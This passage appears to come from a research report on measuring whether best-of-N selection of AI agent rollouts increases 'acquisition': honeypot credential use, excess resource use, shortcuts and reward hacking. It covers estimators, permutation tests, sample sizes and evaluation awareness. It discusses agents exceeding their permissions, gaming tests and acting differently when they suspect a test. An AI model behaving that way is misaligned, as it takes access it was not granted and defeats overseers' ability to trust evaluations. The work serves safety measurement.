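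Selection for thoroughness could also raise both rates, as in the earlier example. To check for this, the experimenter could run another version of each task with only the useless honeypot. Agent B's tendency to take things wouldn't help it in that version, so its rate would stay at 2% under selection, while a thorough agent's rate would still rise.

Logging whether the agent found each honeypot would also help. Suppose the agent finds the useless account in 40% of unselected rollouts and uses it in 5% of those, for an overall usage rate of 2%. If the agent explores more in selected rollouts and finds the account in 80% of them, the overall rate will double to 4% even though the agent is no more willing to use the account once it finds it.

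### Several honeypots in one rollout

Putting more honeypots in each rollout yields more data, but the agent's decisions about them may not be independent because they share the same history. An agent that has justified using one account may apply the same reasoning to the next, and an account with broad access may make other honeypots easier to take or unnecessary. An agent that suspects a test may avoid all the honeypots.

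Suppose an agent meets five honeypots in each of 100 rollouts and takes ten of the 500, a rate of 2%. If the 500 were independent trials, the 95% interval would be about 1.0% to 3.6%. But if the agent took all five in two rollouts and none in the other 98, there would be only two independent cases in 100, and the interval would be about 0.2% to 7.0%.

Selection adds to the problem because the selector accepts or rejects a whole rollout, including every taking in it. The analysis should therefore treat the rollout as the unit, for example by recording whether it contains any taking of a useful honeypot and any taking of a useless one. For the paired design, the experimenter could also run versions with each honeypot alone. If the taking rates differ from those in the version with both, the honeypots are affecting each other.

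### Selecting rollouts that recognise the test

Selection can also change how often the delivered rollouts show evaluation awareness. When the agent reasons more carefully, it might be more likely both to solve the task and to notice that it is being tested. If noticing makes the agent avoid honeypots, selection will appear to make it less acquisitive. The table gives an invented example with 1,000 rollouts.

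| Type of rollout | Number | Success rate | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises the test, takes nothing | 500 | 80% | 400 |
| Does not recognise it, takes the honeypot | 40 | 50% | 20 |
| Does not recognise it, takes nothing | 460 | 20% | 92 |

The agent takes the honeypot in 40 of 1,000 rollouts (4.0%) before selection and in 20 of the 512 successful rollouts (3.9%) after it, so the overall rate barely changes. But among rollouts in which the agent doesn't recognise the test, the rate rises from 8.0% to 17.9%. This increase would matter more than the overall rate in real use, because the agent has less reason to suspect a test there.

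The bias could also be in the opposite direction. Souly and colleagues note that a model which strongly suspects a test may refuse the task. Refusals fail, so a pass/fail selector would discard them and keep the rollouts in which the agent suspected nothing. Their own testing tool has a similar effect, because it can return to an earlier point in a conversation and try again if the model refuses or mentions a test. The final branch is therefore more likely to be free of suspicion, so they report results for all branches as well as the last one.

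An experimenter should report separate rates for rollouts with and without signs that the agent knew it was being tested, although some rollouts would still end up in the wrong group because an agent can know this without showing it. If developers retrain an agent on selected rollouts, peralice's method offers another check. The experimenter would run the original agent, the retrained agent and a copy trained on randomly chosen rollouts, each with and without a line announcing the test. If the announcement reduces how often the agent takes the honeypot much more in the agent trained on selected rollouts than in the copy trained on random ones, selection has probably made the agent more sensitive to being tested.

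## Estimating drift at every N from one pool of rollouts

The most direct way to add a selector to these honeypot tasks would be to run best-of-N many times and count how often the delivered rollout contains acquisition. This takes a lot of compute, since a hundred deliveries require 1,600 rollouts at N = 16 and 6,400 at N = 64.

It takes less compute to run the agent M times on each task without selection and record the selector's score and an acquisition label for every rollout. These scores and labels are enough to estimate the selected rate for every N up to M.

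### Weighting each rollout by its rank

Suppose M = 8. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight rollouts, and each set of four could have been the candidates in a best-of-4 draw. The estimated selected rate at N = 4 is the share of those 70 sets in which the highest-scoring rollout contains acquisition.

Nobody has to list the sets. Sort the rollouts by score, so that rank 1 is the lowest and rank M the highest. The rollout of rank *i* wins a set only if the other N − 1 members all come from the *i* − 1 rollouts below it. Its share of wins is therefore

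*w*ᵢ = C(*i* − 1, N − 1) / C(M, N)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, and is zero if *b* is larger than *a*. Adding up the weights of the acquiring rollouts gives the estimate. In this example, the rollouts of ranks 3 and 8 contain acquisition.

| Rank | Acquisition | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | No | 12.5% | 3.6% | 0% | 0% |
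| 3 | Yes | 12.5% | 7.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | No | 12.5% | 10.7% | 1.4% | 0% |
| 5 | No | 12.5% | 14.3% | 5.7% | 0% |
| 6 | No | 12.5% | 17.9% | 14.3% | 0% |
| 7 | No | 12.5% | 21.4% | 28.6% | 0% |
| 8 | Yes | 12.5% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 100% |
| **Estimated selected rate** | | **25%** | **32%** | **50%** | **100%** |

The value at N = 1 is the base rate, so subtracting it from the value at any larger N gives the drift at that N on this task. The experimenter then averages the drift over tasks.

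The estimate is unbiased, because N rollouts picked at random from the pool have the same distribution as N fresh ones. *WebGPT* (2021), a paper on a language model that answers questions by browsing the web, gives this estimator in an appendix. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) used it with 256 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which covered every N up to 256. Both papers used one model's scores to choose the winner and another's to evaluate it, just as the acquisition label here is separate from the score.

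The pool also gives an estimate of the cap, which is the highest acquisition rate any selector could have. If *c* of the M rollouts contain acquisition, the cap is 1 − C(M − *c*, N)/C(M, N). In the example, the cap is 46% at N = 2 and 79% at N = 4. A selector that avoids acquisition whenever it can would have a rate of 3.6% at N = 2 and zero at N = 4.

The scores alone cannot replace the labels. In *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 512 answers from three models for each of 1,319 school maths problems. As N grew, the average score of the selected answer kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then fell.

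### Tied scores

A test suite that only passes or fails rollouts produces two scores, so many rollouts tie. AI judges also produce many ties. Landesberg (2026) found in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* that GPT-5 used only about 20 different values when asked to score chat answers from 0 to 100, so 67% of pairs tied.

Tied rollouts should share their total weight equally. Suppose the rollouts ranked 6 to 8 in the example passed the tests and those ranked 1 to 5 failed. At N = 4, the three passing rollouts have 93% of the weight, or 31% each, and the five failing ones have 1.4% each. The estimated selected rate is then 32% instead of 50%. At N = 8 it is 33%, because one of the three passing rollouts contains acquisition. Without sharing, the estimate at N = 8 would be 0% or 100%, depending on the order in which the computer happened to list the files.

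### Why the estimate gets noisier near M

At N = 8 the whole estimate depends on a single rollout. In general, an estimate is roughly as precise as one from 1/Σ*w*ᵢ² equally weighted rollouts. In the untied example, this number is 8 at N = 1, 5.6 at N = 2, 2.8 at N = 4 and 1 at N = 8. At N = 16, a pool of 64 rollouts gives only about as much precision as seven equally weighted ones.

Drawing the N rollouts with replacement gives a less noisy but biased estimate, in which rank *i* has the weight (*i*/M)^N − ((*i* − 1)/M)^N. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2021) compared ways to estimate the best result of N training runs from a larger set of runs. The unbiased method varied the most between samples, increasingly so as N grew, and the method that draws with replacement had the smallest average squared error.

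In the example, these weights give selected rates of 31%, 43% and 66% at N = 2, 4 and 8. The rates are lower because some draws repeat. Eight draws from eight rollouts include only about 5.3 different ones on average, which makes the estimate closer to its values at smaller N. Averaging over many tasks reduces noise but not this bias, so the unbiased weights are better for a drift test with many tasks, provided M is well above the largest N of interest.

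### Comparing each task with itself

The experimenter has to rank the rollouts separately for each task. Suppose an agent runs eight times on an easy task and eight times on a hard one. On the easy task, every score is above 80 and half the rollouts contain acquisition. On the hard task, every score is below 30 and no rollout contains acquisition. Within each task, acquisition is unrelated to score, so best-of-N leaves the rate at 50% on the easy task and 0% on the hard one, for an average of 25% at every N. If the experimenter ranked all 16 rollouts together, the winner would nearly always come from the easy task, and the estimate at N = 4 would be about 48%.

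Reversals of this kind occur in real agent data. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, analysed 9,374 rollouts by 19 coding agents on the same 500 tasks. Across tasks, longer rollouts tend to fail more often, but among rollouts on the same task they tend to fail less often, so the overall pattern reflects task difficulty. The rollouts they compared within each task came from different agents, which also differ in skill, whereas a drift test needs rollouts by the same agent on the same task.

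The selector's quality can also look better across tasks than within them. In Landesberg's data, the judge's scores correlated with reference ratings at 0.47 over all answers, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Its picks achieved just 21% of a perfect selector's improvement over random choice.

Differences between tasks do matter if a developer filters training data across tasks, such as by keeping the top half of all rollouts by score. In the example above, every rollout kept would come from the easy task, and half of them would contain acquisition even though there was no drift on either task. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) recommends evaluating such a filter on the set it selects and separately reporting how well it ranks answers within each prompt. A drift study could likewise report the acquisition rate in the filtered data alongside the average drift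 within tasks.

### Shuffling scores within a task

Even if score and acquisition were unrelated, the estimated drift would rarely be exactly zero. A permutation test shows how large it would tend to be:

1. Keep each rollout's acquisition label fixed, and shuffle the scores among the rollouts of the same task.
2. Recalculate the weights and the average drift over all tasks.
3. Repeat this several thousand times, and count how often the shuffled drift is at least as large as the real one.

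If *b* of *k* shuffles reach the real value, the p-value is (*b* + 1)/(*k* + 1). The extra 1 counts the real arrangement, which is also possible under chance. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) warns that many software packages leave it out and so can report a p-value of exactly zero.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains why shuffling within groups is valid. If score and acquisition are unrelated on a task, every assignment of that task's scores to its rollouts is equally likely. Shuffling across tasks would also break the link between score and difficulty, so the false drift in the earlier example could appear significant in a comparison that pooled the tasks.

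A single task gives little evidence. If score is unrelated to acquisition, the two acquiring rollouts in the first table are equally likely to occupy any of 28 pairs of ranks, and 7 of those pairs include rank 8. The rise from 25% to 100% at N = 8 therefore has a p-value of 0.25. If the top-scoring rollout contained acquisition in ten of 20 such tasks, where chance would give five on average, the p-value would be about 0.014. Tasks where all or none of the rollouts contain acquisition add nothing to the test.

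Testing only the most striking N on the curve requires a correction for having selected it, as testing OLMo-3's highest checkpoint did. One way is to compare the largest drift across all N in the real data with the largest drift across all N in each shuffle. Each drift should first be divided by its typical spread under shuffling, or the noisy drifts at N near M will dominate. Schweisthal and colleagues similarly calculate confidence bounds that hold for all their values of N at once.

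Shuffling tests whether score and acquisition are related on these tasks. A claim about similar tasks also has to allow for variation between tasks, some of which may share files or a design. *FDE-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on configuring software environments, compares two models by randomly flipping the sign of the difference between them, with one flip for each of 14 families of related tasks. The same method would work for the difference between selected and base rates. The number of families limits how small the p-value can be. Fourteen families give 16,384 combinations of signs, but five give only 32, so with five the two-sided p-value could not fall below 0.06.

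### Whole distributions of resource use

A yes-or-no label works for permissions, but computing time varies by degree. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran coding agents four times on each of 500 tasks. On the same task, the run that used the most tokens typically used about twice as many as the run that used the fewest, but it could use up to thirty times as many. A few runs that extreme can determine the average.

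The rank weights give the whole distribution of use among selected rollouts. For any threshold *t*, the share of selected rollouts that use more than *t* is the total weight of the rollouts whose use is above *t*. Suppose the lowest-scoring of eight rollouts got stuck in a loop and used 20 hours of computing time, the highest-scoring used 8 hours, and the other six used 2 hours each.

| | No selection | Best-of-4 |
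|---|---|---|
| Average use | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| Share above 5 hours | 25% | 50% |
| Share above 10 hours | 12.5% | 0% |

The averages are the same, even though selection has removed the stuck rollout and made the 8-hour one four times as common. An experimenter can test for such a change by finding the largest gap between the two distributions across all thresholds and comparing it with the largest gap in each shuffle.

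Tasks also differ in how much computing time they need, so adding up hours would give long tasks the most influence. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) handles a similar problem with scores by replacing each score with its rank in the prompt's own pool, divided by M + 1, with tied values sharing their average rank. Ranking resource use the same way makes the unselected average 0.5 on every task. If there were no ties, a selector that always picked the rollout with the highest resource use would average N/(N + 1), or 0.8 at N = 4. The rollouts in the table average 0.58 after best-of-4 selection, so the selector mildly favours rollouts that use more resources.

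### Scores that choose a winner cannot also evaluate it

The winner's curse affects measurement as well as selection. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) submitted the same model twice to Chatbot Arena, where users vote on anonymous answers. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. A developer who kept only the higher score would have gained 17 points from luck.

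*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the size of this error. If the measured scores of K candidates have a standard deviation of σ, and a fraction *h*² of their variance reflects real differences, the winner's score is too high by an average of (1 − *h*²)σκ, where κ is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. With eight candidates, κ is 1.42, so if σ is 10 points and half the variance is noise, the winner's score is about 7 points too high on average.

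*Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) studies judges that give a different score each time they read the same answer. Its method needs several scores for each candidate. It leaves out one score per candidate, chooses the winner by the average of the others, and evaluates that winner by its left-out score. It repeats this with each score left out in turn and averages the results.

For example, a judge scores rollout A at 90, 50 and 55, and rollout B at 60, 65 and 55. A has the higher average, 65. If the first scores are left out, B wins and is evaluated at its left-out score, 60. If the second or third scores are left out, A wins and is evaluated at 50 or 55, so its lucky 90 helps it win but doesn't count towards its evaluation. The holdout estimate is the average of the three evaluations, 55.

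Shah and Li prove that, with K scores per candidate and a selector that uses J of them, an unbiased estimate of the winner's quality is possible if and only if J is smaller than K. If the selector uses every score, one fresh score for the winner makes an unbiased estimate possible. In simulations with true quality between 0 and 1, reusing the selection scores overstated the winner's quality by 0.02 to 0.43, while estimates from held-out scores were correct to within chance. The held-out estimates were noisier, however, and in some simulations the biased estimate was closer to the truth on average.

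The guarantee fails if a judge repeats its mistakes. In simulations, the holdout estimate was too high by 0.04 when 10% of the variance in the judge's errors was common to all scores of the same candidate, and by 0.24 when 80% was. The method has not been tested with a real judge.

### Keeping the selector and the labeller apart

A judge that misses an act of acquisition once will probably miss it again, so rescoring with the same judge cannot make its labels reliable. These errors can make acquisition appear to fall under selection when it actually rises. Suppose 100 of 1,000 rollouts contain acquisition, and the judge detects and rejects 60 of them. Rollouts with acquisition succeed 90% of the time, and the rest succeed 30% of the time. At large N, the selector picks among the 36 successes with undetected acquisition and the 270 without any. Selection therefore raises the true acquisition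 rate from 10% to 11.8%, while the rate based on the judge's labels falls from 6% to zero.

Using a different AI model for the labels may not be enough. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) applied best-of-16 selection to 1,920 candidate programs whose correctness was known from unit tests. Judges from several model families misjudged the selected programs, too generously or too harshly depending on how strictly their instructions were worded. A program that checks the environment, like the scorers in *Instrumental Choices*, is less likely to share the selector's errors. The labeler should also not see the scores.

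An independent labeller will still make mistakes. If it finds 80% of real acquisitions and wrongly flags 1% of other rollouts, a rise from 2% to 5% will appear as a rise from 2.6% to 5.0%, and the measured enrichment factor will fall from 2.5 to 1.9. This calculation assumes the error rates are the same at every score. If acquisition is better hidden in high-scoring rollouts, the labeller will miss more of it in the rollouts that selection favours.

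Careful audits are expensive, but each task may need only one. Schweisthal and colleagues combine cheap predictions for every answer with one reliable measurement per prompt. In a simplified version for drift, a program labels all M rollouts, and an expert audits one chosen at random. The experimenter calculates the selected rate from the program's labels, then adds

M*w*ⱼ(*a*ⱼ − *â*ⱼ)

where *w*ⱼ is the audited rollout's weight, *a*ⱼ the expert's label and *â*ⱼ the program's. Averaged over many tasks, this removes the effect of the program's errors. In one of their simulations at N = 256, the predictions alone were off by 0.37, with confidence intervals so narrow that they never contained the true value. The corrected estimate was off by only 0.003 on average, but its intervals were 0.46 wide, compared with 0.05 at N = 8. A single audit can change a task's estimate greatly at large N, because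 M*w*ⱼ can be as large as N.

### When the pool cannot stand in for new rollouts

The method requires that each rollout's score not depend on the other rollouts in the pool. This is true of a test suite but not of a judge that compares candidates. Developers have a reason to use such judges, because in one of Landesberg's experiments, asking the judge to compare two answers directly reduced ties from 60% to 4%. To estimate drift with a judge of this kind, an experimenter would have to draw many random sets of N rollouts from the pool and run the judge on each set.

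The number of scores per rollout should also match the number the real selector uses. If the real selector scores each rollout once, ranking the pool by an average of five scores would estimate the drift of a less noisy selector.

We also cannot use a pool to predict what retraining on the winners will do. Wang and colleagues found that one model learned during reinforcement learning to earn extra reward through formatting, with no real gain in quality. Best-of-N selection from the original model, using the same reward model, did not produce this effect even at N = 256.

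The method doesn't work for turn-level selection, because the selector's picks can lead the agent into states that no rollout in the pool reached. The experimenter can still use saved candidates for comparisons at a single turn, as in the comparison with a random pick on Terminal-Bench and the replay of saved robot actions. The rank weights apply there too, if the experimenter ranks only candidates proposed from the same state. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) restricts its permutation test in the same way, swapping results only between branches that start from the same saved state. But single-turn results don't add up to the drift over a whole rollout. To measure that, the experimenter has to run new rollouts for each N, with the selector choosing at every turn, and compare them with unselected rollouts of the same tasks.

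## How many rollouts a test needs

An unbiased estimate of drift is right on average, but a single study of a rare behaviour can easily miss a real increase. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects a difference of a given size if that difference exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power and treat a difference as detected if its p-value is below 0.05.

### Comparing two rates

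Suppose an experimenter compares unselected rollouts, with a true acquisition rate of *p*₁, and selected rollouts, with a true rate of *p*₂. If every rollout is independent, the number each arm needs is approximately

*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p̄* is the average of the two rates. This is the formula for two proportions in *Statistical primer*, a guide to sample sizes for medical researchers. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% threshold and the 0.84 to 80% power.

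| Base rate | Selected rate | Independent rollouts per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1% | 4,700 |
| 1% | 1.5% | 7,750 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 1% | 3% | 770 |
| 5% | 10% | 435 |
| 17.6% | 35.2% | 100 |

Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 rollouts per arm, which would contain only about 23 acquisitions in one arm and 46 in the other. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* notes that halving the expected effect quadruples the sample needed to compare averages. Here, halving the rise from one percentage point to half a point multiplies the sample by 3.3, because outcomes also vary less when the rate is lower.

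### Several rollouts of the same task

Repeated rollouts of one task are not independent, because some tasks tempt an agent more than others. The within-task correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks. With *m* rollouts per task, the required sample grows by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

With four rollouts per task and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.9. Each arm then needs about 4,400 rollouts, spread over 1,100 tasks.

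Nobody seems to have measured this correlation for acquisition, so 0.3 is an assumption. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measured it for correct answers on GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning and tools. It ranged from 0.304 for GPT-4o on the hardest questions to 0.774 for GPT-5 on easier ones. At 0.774, each arm would need about 7,700 rollouts. Acquisition could be just as uneven across tasks, as the shortcuts in *Instrumental Choices* were.

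Scores can also vary more when tasks resemble each other. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, gave a small model 100 maths problems at a time. The score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. An experimenter who generates 100 honeypots by rewording ten designs could get similarly noisy scores.

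The usual remedy is to resample whole groups of related tasks when calculating an interval, but this fails with very few groups. When all 40 tasks came from a single code repository, Qiu found that such intervals never contained the true score, because differences between repositories can't be measured from just one. Earlier results can supply this information. Data from ten public coding agents predicted, to within about 3%, how much the typical error for other agents would change when the tasks were concentrated in two or more repositories.

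Running both arms on the same tasks recovers some of the precision lost to clustering. If a task has a high acquisition rate in both arms, subtracting one arm's rate from the other's cancels the part they share. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a sample-size formula for this paired comparison. The table applies it to a rise in the acquisition rate from 1% to 2%, with four rollouts per task in each arm and a within-task correlation of 0.3.

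| Correlation between the arms' rates across tasks | Tasks | Rollouts per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (or different tasks in each arm) | 1,100 | 4,400 |
| 0.5 | 770 | 3,100 |
| 0.8 | 575 | 2,300 |
| 1 | 445 | 1,800 |

At a correlation of 0.8, pairing makes up for all the precision lost to clustering. Pairing helps less if selection raises acquisition a lot on some tasks and not at all on others.

### Selected rollouts and generated rollouts

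The numbers for the selected arm are counts of delivered rollouts. Each independent best-of-16 result requires 16 generated rollouts, so 2,300 results require about 37,000 generated rollouts and 4,400 require about 70,000.

If there are no ties and the pool is much larger than N, reusing a pool of M rollouts with the rank weights gives an estimate about as precise as one from 2M/N independent results. Dividing the same pool into separate groups of N would give only M/N results, so using the weights takes about half as many rollouts for the same precision.

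The reduction in rollouts is larger with a pass/fail selector because all the passing rollouts contribute equally to the estimate. If 20 of 64 rollouts pass, the estimate at N = 16 is about as precise as one from 20 independent results, whereas splitting the 64 into separate groups of 16 would give only four. At large N, testing a pass/fail selector therefore takes far fewer rollouts than testing a graded one.

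Turn-level selection has no such pool to reuse. Based on the token use reported in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, 2,300 attempts with eight candidates per turn would use as many tokens as 13,000 to 20,000 attempts without selection.

### What the coding-agent counts can exclude

The reward-hacking check on Terminal-Bench found 4 cases in 430 passing attempts without selection and 13 in 1,870 with it. The rates are 0.93% and 0.70%, which gives a risk ratio (the second rate divided by the first) of 0.75. For counts this small, the uncertainty is easiest to calculate on the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error is

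√(1/4 − 1/430 + 1/13 − 1/1,870) = 0.57

The 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.25 to 2.3, so selection could have cut reward hacking to a quarter or more than doubled it. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the two small counts, 4 and 13, so thousands more attempts with selection would barely narrow the interval unless more were also run without selection.

If selection had doubled a true rate of 0.93%, a study of this size would have had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting it. That estimate assumes the attempts were independent, but they were not, because they came from four trials on each of 89 tasks. Two of the four unselected cases were on the same task.

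The interval is also approximate. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that error bars based on the normal distribution are usually much too narrow for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items. One arm here has only four events, which is a more serious limit than the number of attempts.

### When a study finds no cases

A test can find zero cases in *n* rollouts even when the true rate is above zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use 3/*n* as the upper 95% limit on the rate. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples larger than 30 and advises readers to ask how thoroughly a study looked for the effect. If a log misses half of all acquisitions, the upper limit doubles to about 6/*n*.

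Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each took no shortcuts in 168 runs of *Instrumental Choices*, so the 95% upper limit on each model's shortcut rate is about 3/168, or 1.8%. If a selector always picked a rollout with a shortcut when there was one, best-of-16 would raise a 1.8% rate to 1 − 0.982^16, or about 25%.

The 25% figure is an upper bound because it combines several unfavourable assumptions. It uses the highest base rate compatible with the data, though the true rate may be zero. It assumes the selector picks rollouts that take shortcuts, whereas a pass/fail selector would have almost no effect on jobs that agents complete 98.9% of the time. It also assumes the rate is the same on every task. An agent that always acquired something on one task in 56 and never on the others would also average 1.8%, but no selector could raise its rate.

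Clustering has the opposite effect on the base-rate limit. With three runs per version of each job and a within-task correlation of 0.3, the 168 runs provide about as much information as 105 independent runs, which raises the limit to 2.9%.

The rule of three also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes in a discussion of drug safety. Only 21 of each model's runs had a blocked official route, where selection is most likely to favour shortcuts. That is too few for the rule, but solving (1 − *p*)^21 = 5% gives an upper limit of 13%. The ceiling for best-of-16 on those jobs would be about 90%, so we can conclude very little about them from the zeros.

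For low rates, the ceiling is about 3N/*n*. To keep it below 1% at N = 16, an experimenter would need about 4,800 independent rollouts with no acquisition.

### Forecasting acquisition that nobody has seen

An experimenter could measure how close the agent comes to producing rare cases instead of waiting for them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this by estimating each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the prompt produces the behaviour. A single safe answer from each of two prompts would not reveal that one has a probability of one in a million and the other one in a hundred.

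They convert each probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), and take the ten highest scores in the evaluation set. They then plot these scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high, fit a straight line and extend it to rarer prompts. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, gives reason to expect a straight line in many cases.

For example, suppose that across 1,000 tasks, an agent's acquisition probability is 1% on the worst task and 0.1% on the tenth worst. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −4.6 and −6.9, so the logarithm gets a third closer to zero each time the task becomes ten times rarer. If that pattern continues, the probability will be 4.6% on the worst of 10,000 tasks and 13% on the worst of 100,000.

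Jones and colleagues first tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. They used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 86% of the time. They also generated 100,000 system prompts that gave a model different jobs and personalities, then measured how likely it was to pick power-seeking, self-preserving or self-copying answers to multiple-choice questions. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average. The average error rose to 0.14 when no probability in the evaluation set exceeded 0.5, which is when a developer would most need a forecast.

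The method assumes that the evaluation prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts in real use. It also relies on only ten scores and has been tested only up to 1,000 times the size of the evaluation set. It is harder to use with agents, because the only straightforward way to find the acquisition probability on a task is to run the agent on it many times. Running 100 rollouts on each of 1,000 tasks would take more rollouts than the direct best-of-16 comparison.

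Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, later tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, using the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. Schwarzer and Niekum explain that the line will underestimate the risk if the curve bends upwards beyond the evaluation data, or if real use includes a rare kind of prompt that the evaluation set lacks. An agent that acquires something only when it finds a forgotten administrator password would be an example of the second case. They propose training the model until the forecast works, but this would change the agent that a study of drift is meant to measure.

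*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to estimate the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a single prompt. The method alters the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, samples from the altered model and corrects for the alteration. An answer that is 100 times as likely from the altered model as from the original counts as one-hundredth of a case. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and could estimate rates near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

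For agents, the correction would multiply probability ratios over every token in a long rollout, so a few rollouts could dominate the estimate. An experimenter might avoid this by altering the model only at the turn where it encounters the honeypot. Angell and colleagues similarly alter only the beginning of an answer.

A selector could find many harmful outputs in a model that looks safe. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always picked its most probable next token, but when it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. These are chat answers, but the same calculation applies to agents. The share of tasks with at least one harmful rollout in 10,000 is the highest rate of harmful rollouts that best-of-10,000 selection could produce.

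Forecasting estimates how badly one agent will behave on the worst of many tasks, so it cannot replace a comparison of selected and unselected behaviour. It could help an experimenter decide which tasks need more rollouts.

### Getting more information from each rollout

Choosing tasks with a higher base rate saves the most rollouts. In the tests by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, blocking the official route raised the shortcut rate from 1.9% to 17.6%, and detecting a doubling from 17.6% takes only about 100 independent rollouts per arm. Pass/fail selection can also have a larger effect on blocked tasks, because agents often fail them. But results from blocked tasks would apply only to work where agents meet such obstacles.

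A graded measure, such as computing time, keeps information that a yes-or-no label discards. If selection raises average computing time by a fifth of a standard deviation, about 390 independent rollouts per arm are enough to detect the increase. The measure should count only computing time beyond what the task needs, because otherwise a harmless change in working style could look like drift.

For a fixed number of rollouts, adding tasks usually helps more than repeating them. Repeats average out the agent's randomness but not the differences between tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example in which task differences account for five times as much variation as randomness. In that case, running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten tasks 40 times each. A best-of-N test cannot use just one rollout per task, because it needs at least N to choose from.

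*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) addresses many of the same problems. One of its tests measures whether a model declines offers of more resources, access, autonomy or persistence than its task needs. The test has 30 questions, each worded six ways, and the unit of analysis is the question. Kaplan fine-tuned two small models on varying amounts of harmful medical advice and compared their answers with those of copies trained on correct advice.

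As a check, every version of each model answered every question twice. The two sets of answers should differ only by chance, so the 95% interval for the difference should exclude zero for about 2 of the 40 versions, and it did for 2. The AI classifier that labelled the answers contributed only 2% to 16% of the noise, so more questions would have improved precision more than a better classifier would. A drift study could run the same check by splitting its unselected rollouts in half.

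Kaplan also reports the minimum detectable drift, which shows how large a change a study could have missed and equals 2.8 standard errors (1.96 plus 0.84). It was about 3 percentage points for a model that gave the acceptable answer 95% of the time, and 8 to 11 points for one that did so about 63% of the time.

### Declaring drift negligible

To show that drift is small, an experimenter must choose a margin in advance and show that the confidence interval stays within it. A non-significant result is not enough. If only an increase matters, the upper limit of a 90% interval must be below the margin. Each end of that interval has a 5% chance of error.

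Suppose the base rate is 1%, selection has no effect, and the margin is one percentage point. The test then needs about 1,200 independent rollouts per arm for an 80% chance of success. A margin of half a point requires about 4,900 per arm.

The margin should suit the base rate. Kaplan uses ±5 percentage points as one reference for "no effect", which is reasonable for answers that are acceptable 63% to 95% of the time. If the base rate of acquisition is 1%, the same margin would allow a sixfold increase, from 1% to 6%.

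The conclusion can also depend on whether the margin is set in percentage points or as a ratio. For the coding-agent counts, a 95% interval suited to small numbers runs from a fall of about 1.7 points to a rise of about 0.5. Before allowing for clustering, the data therefore exclude a rise of one point but not a doubling, because the true unselected rate could be so far below the observed 0.93% that doubling it would add less than half a point. A small rise in points matters more if the agent will run millions of times or if a single acquisition could do great damage.

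### A worked plan

A developer wants to know whether using a test suite to pick the best of 8 rollouts makes a coding agent more acquisitive. The rates in the plan below are invented but plausible.

1. Build 400 tasks from at least 100 codebases, each with a honeypot that would help the agent finish. Run the agent four times on each, for 1,600 pilot rollouts.
2. Keep 200 tasks that the agent sometimes passes and sometimes fails, with no more than two from any codebase. Use the pilot to estimate the noise, then set its rollouts aside.
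3. Run the agent 16 times on each remaining task, for 3,200 new rollouts. Record the test result and, separately, whether the agent acquired anything.
4. Calculate the drift on each task with the rank weights, sharing the weight among ties. Average over tasks, and resample whole codebases to get the interval.

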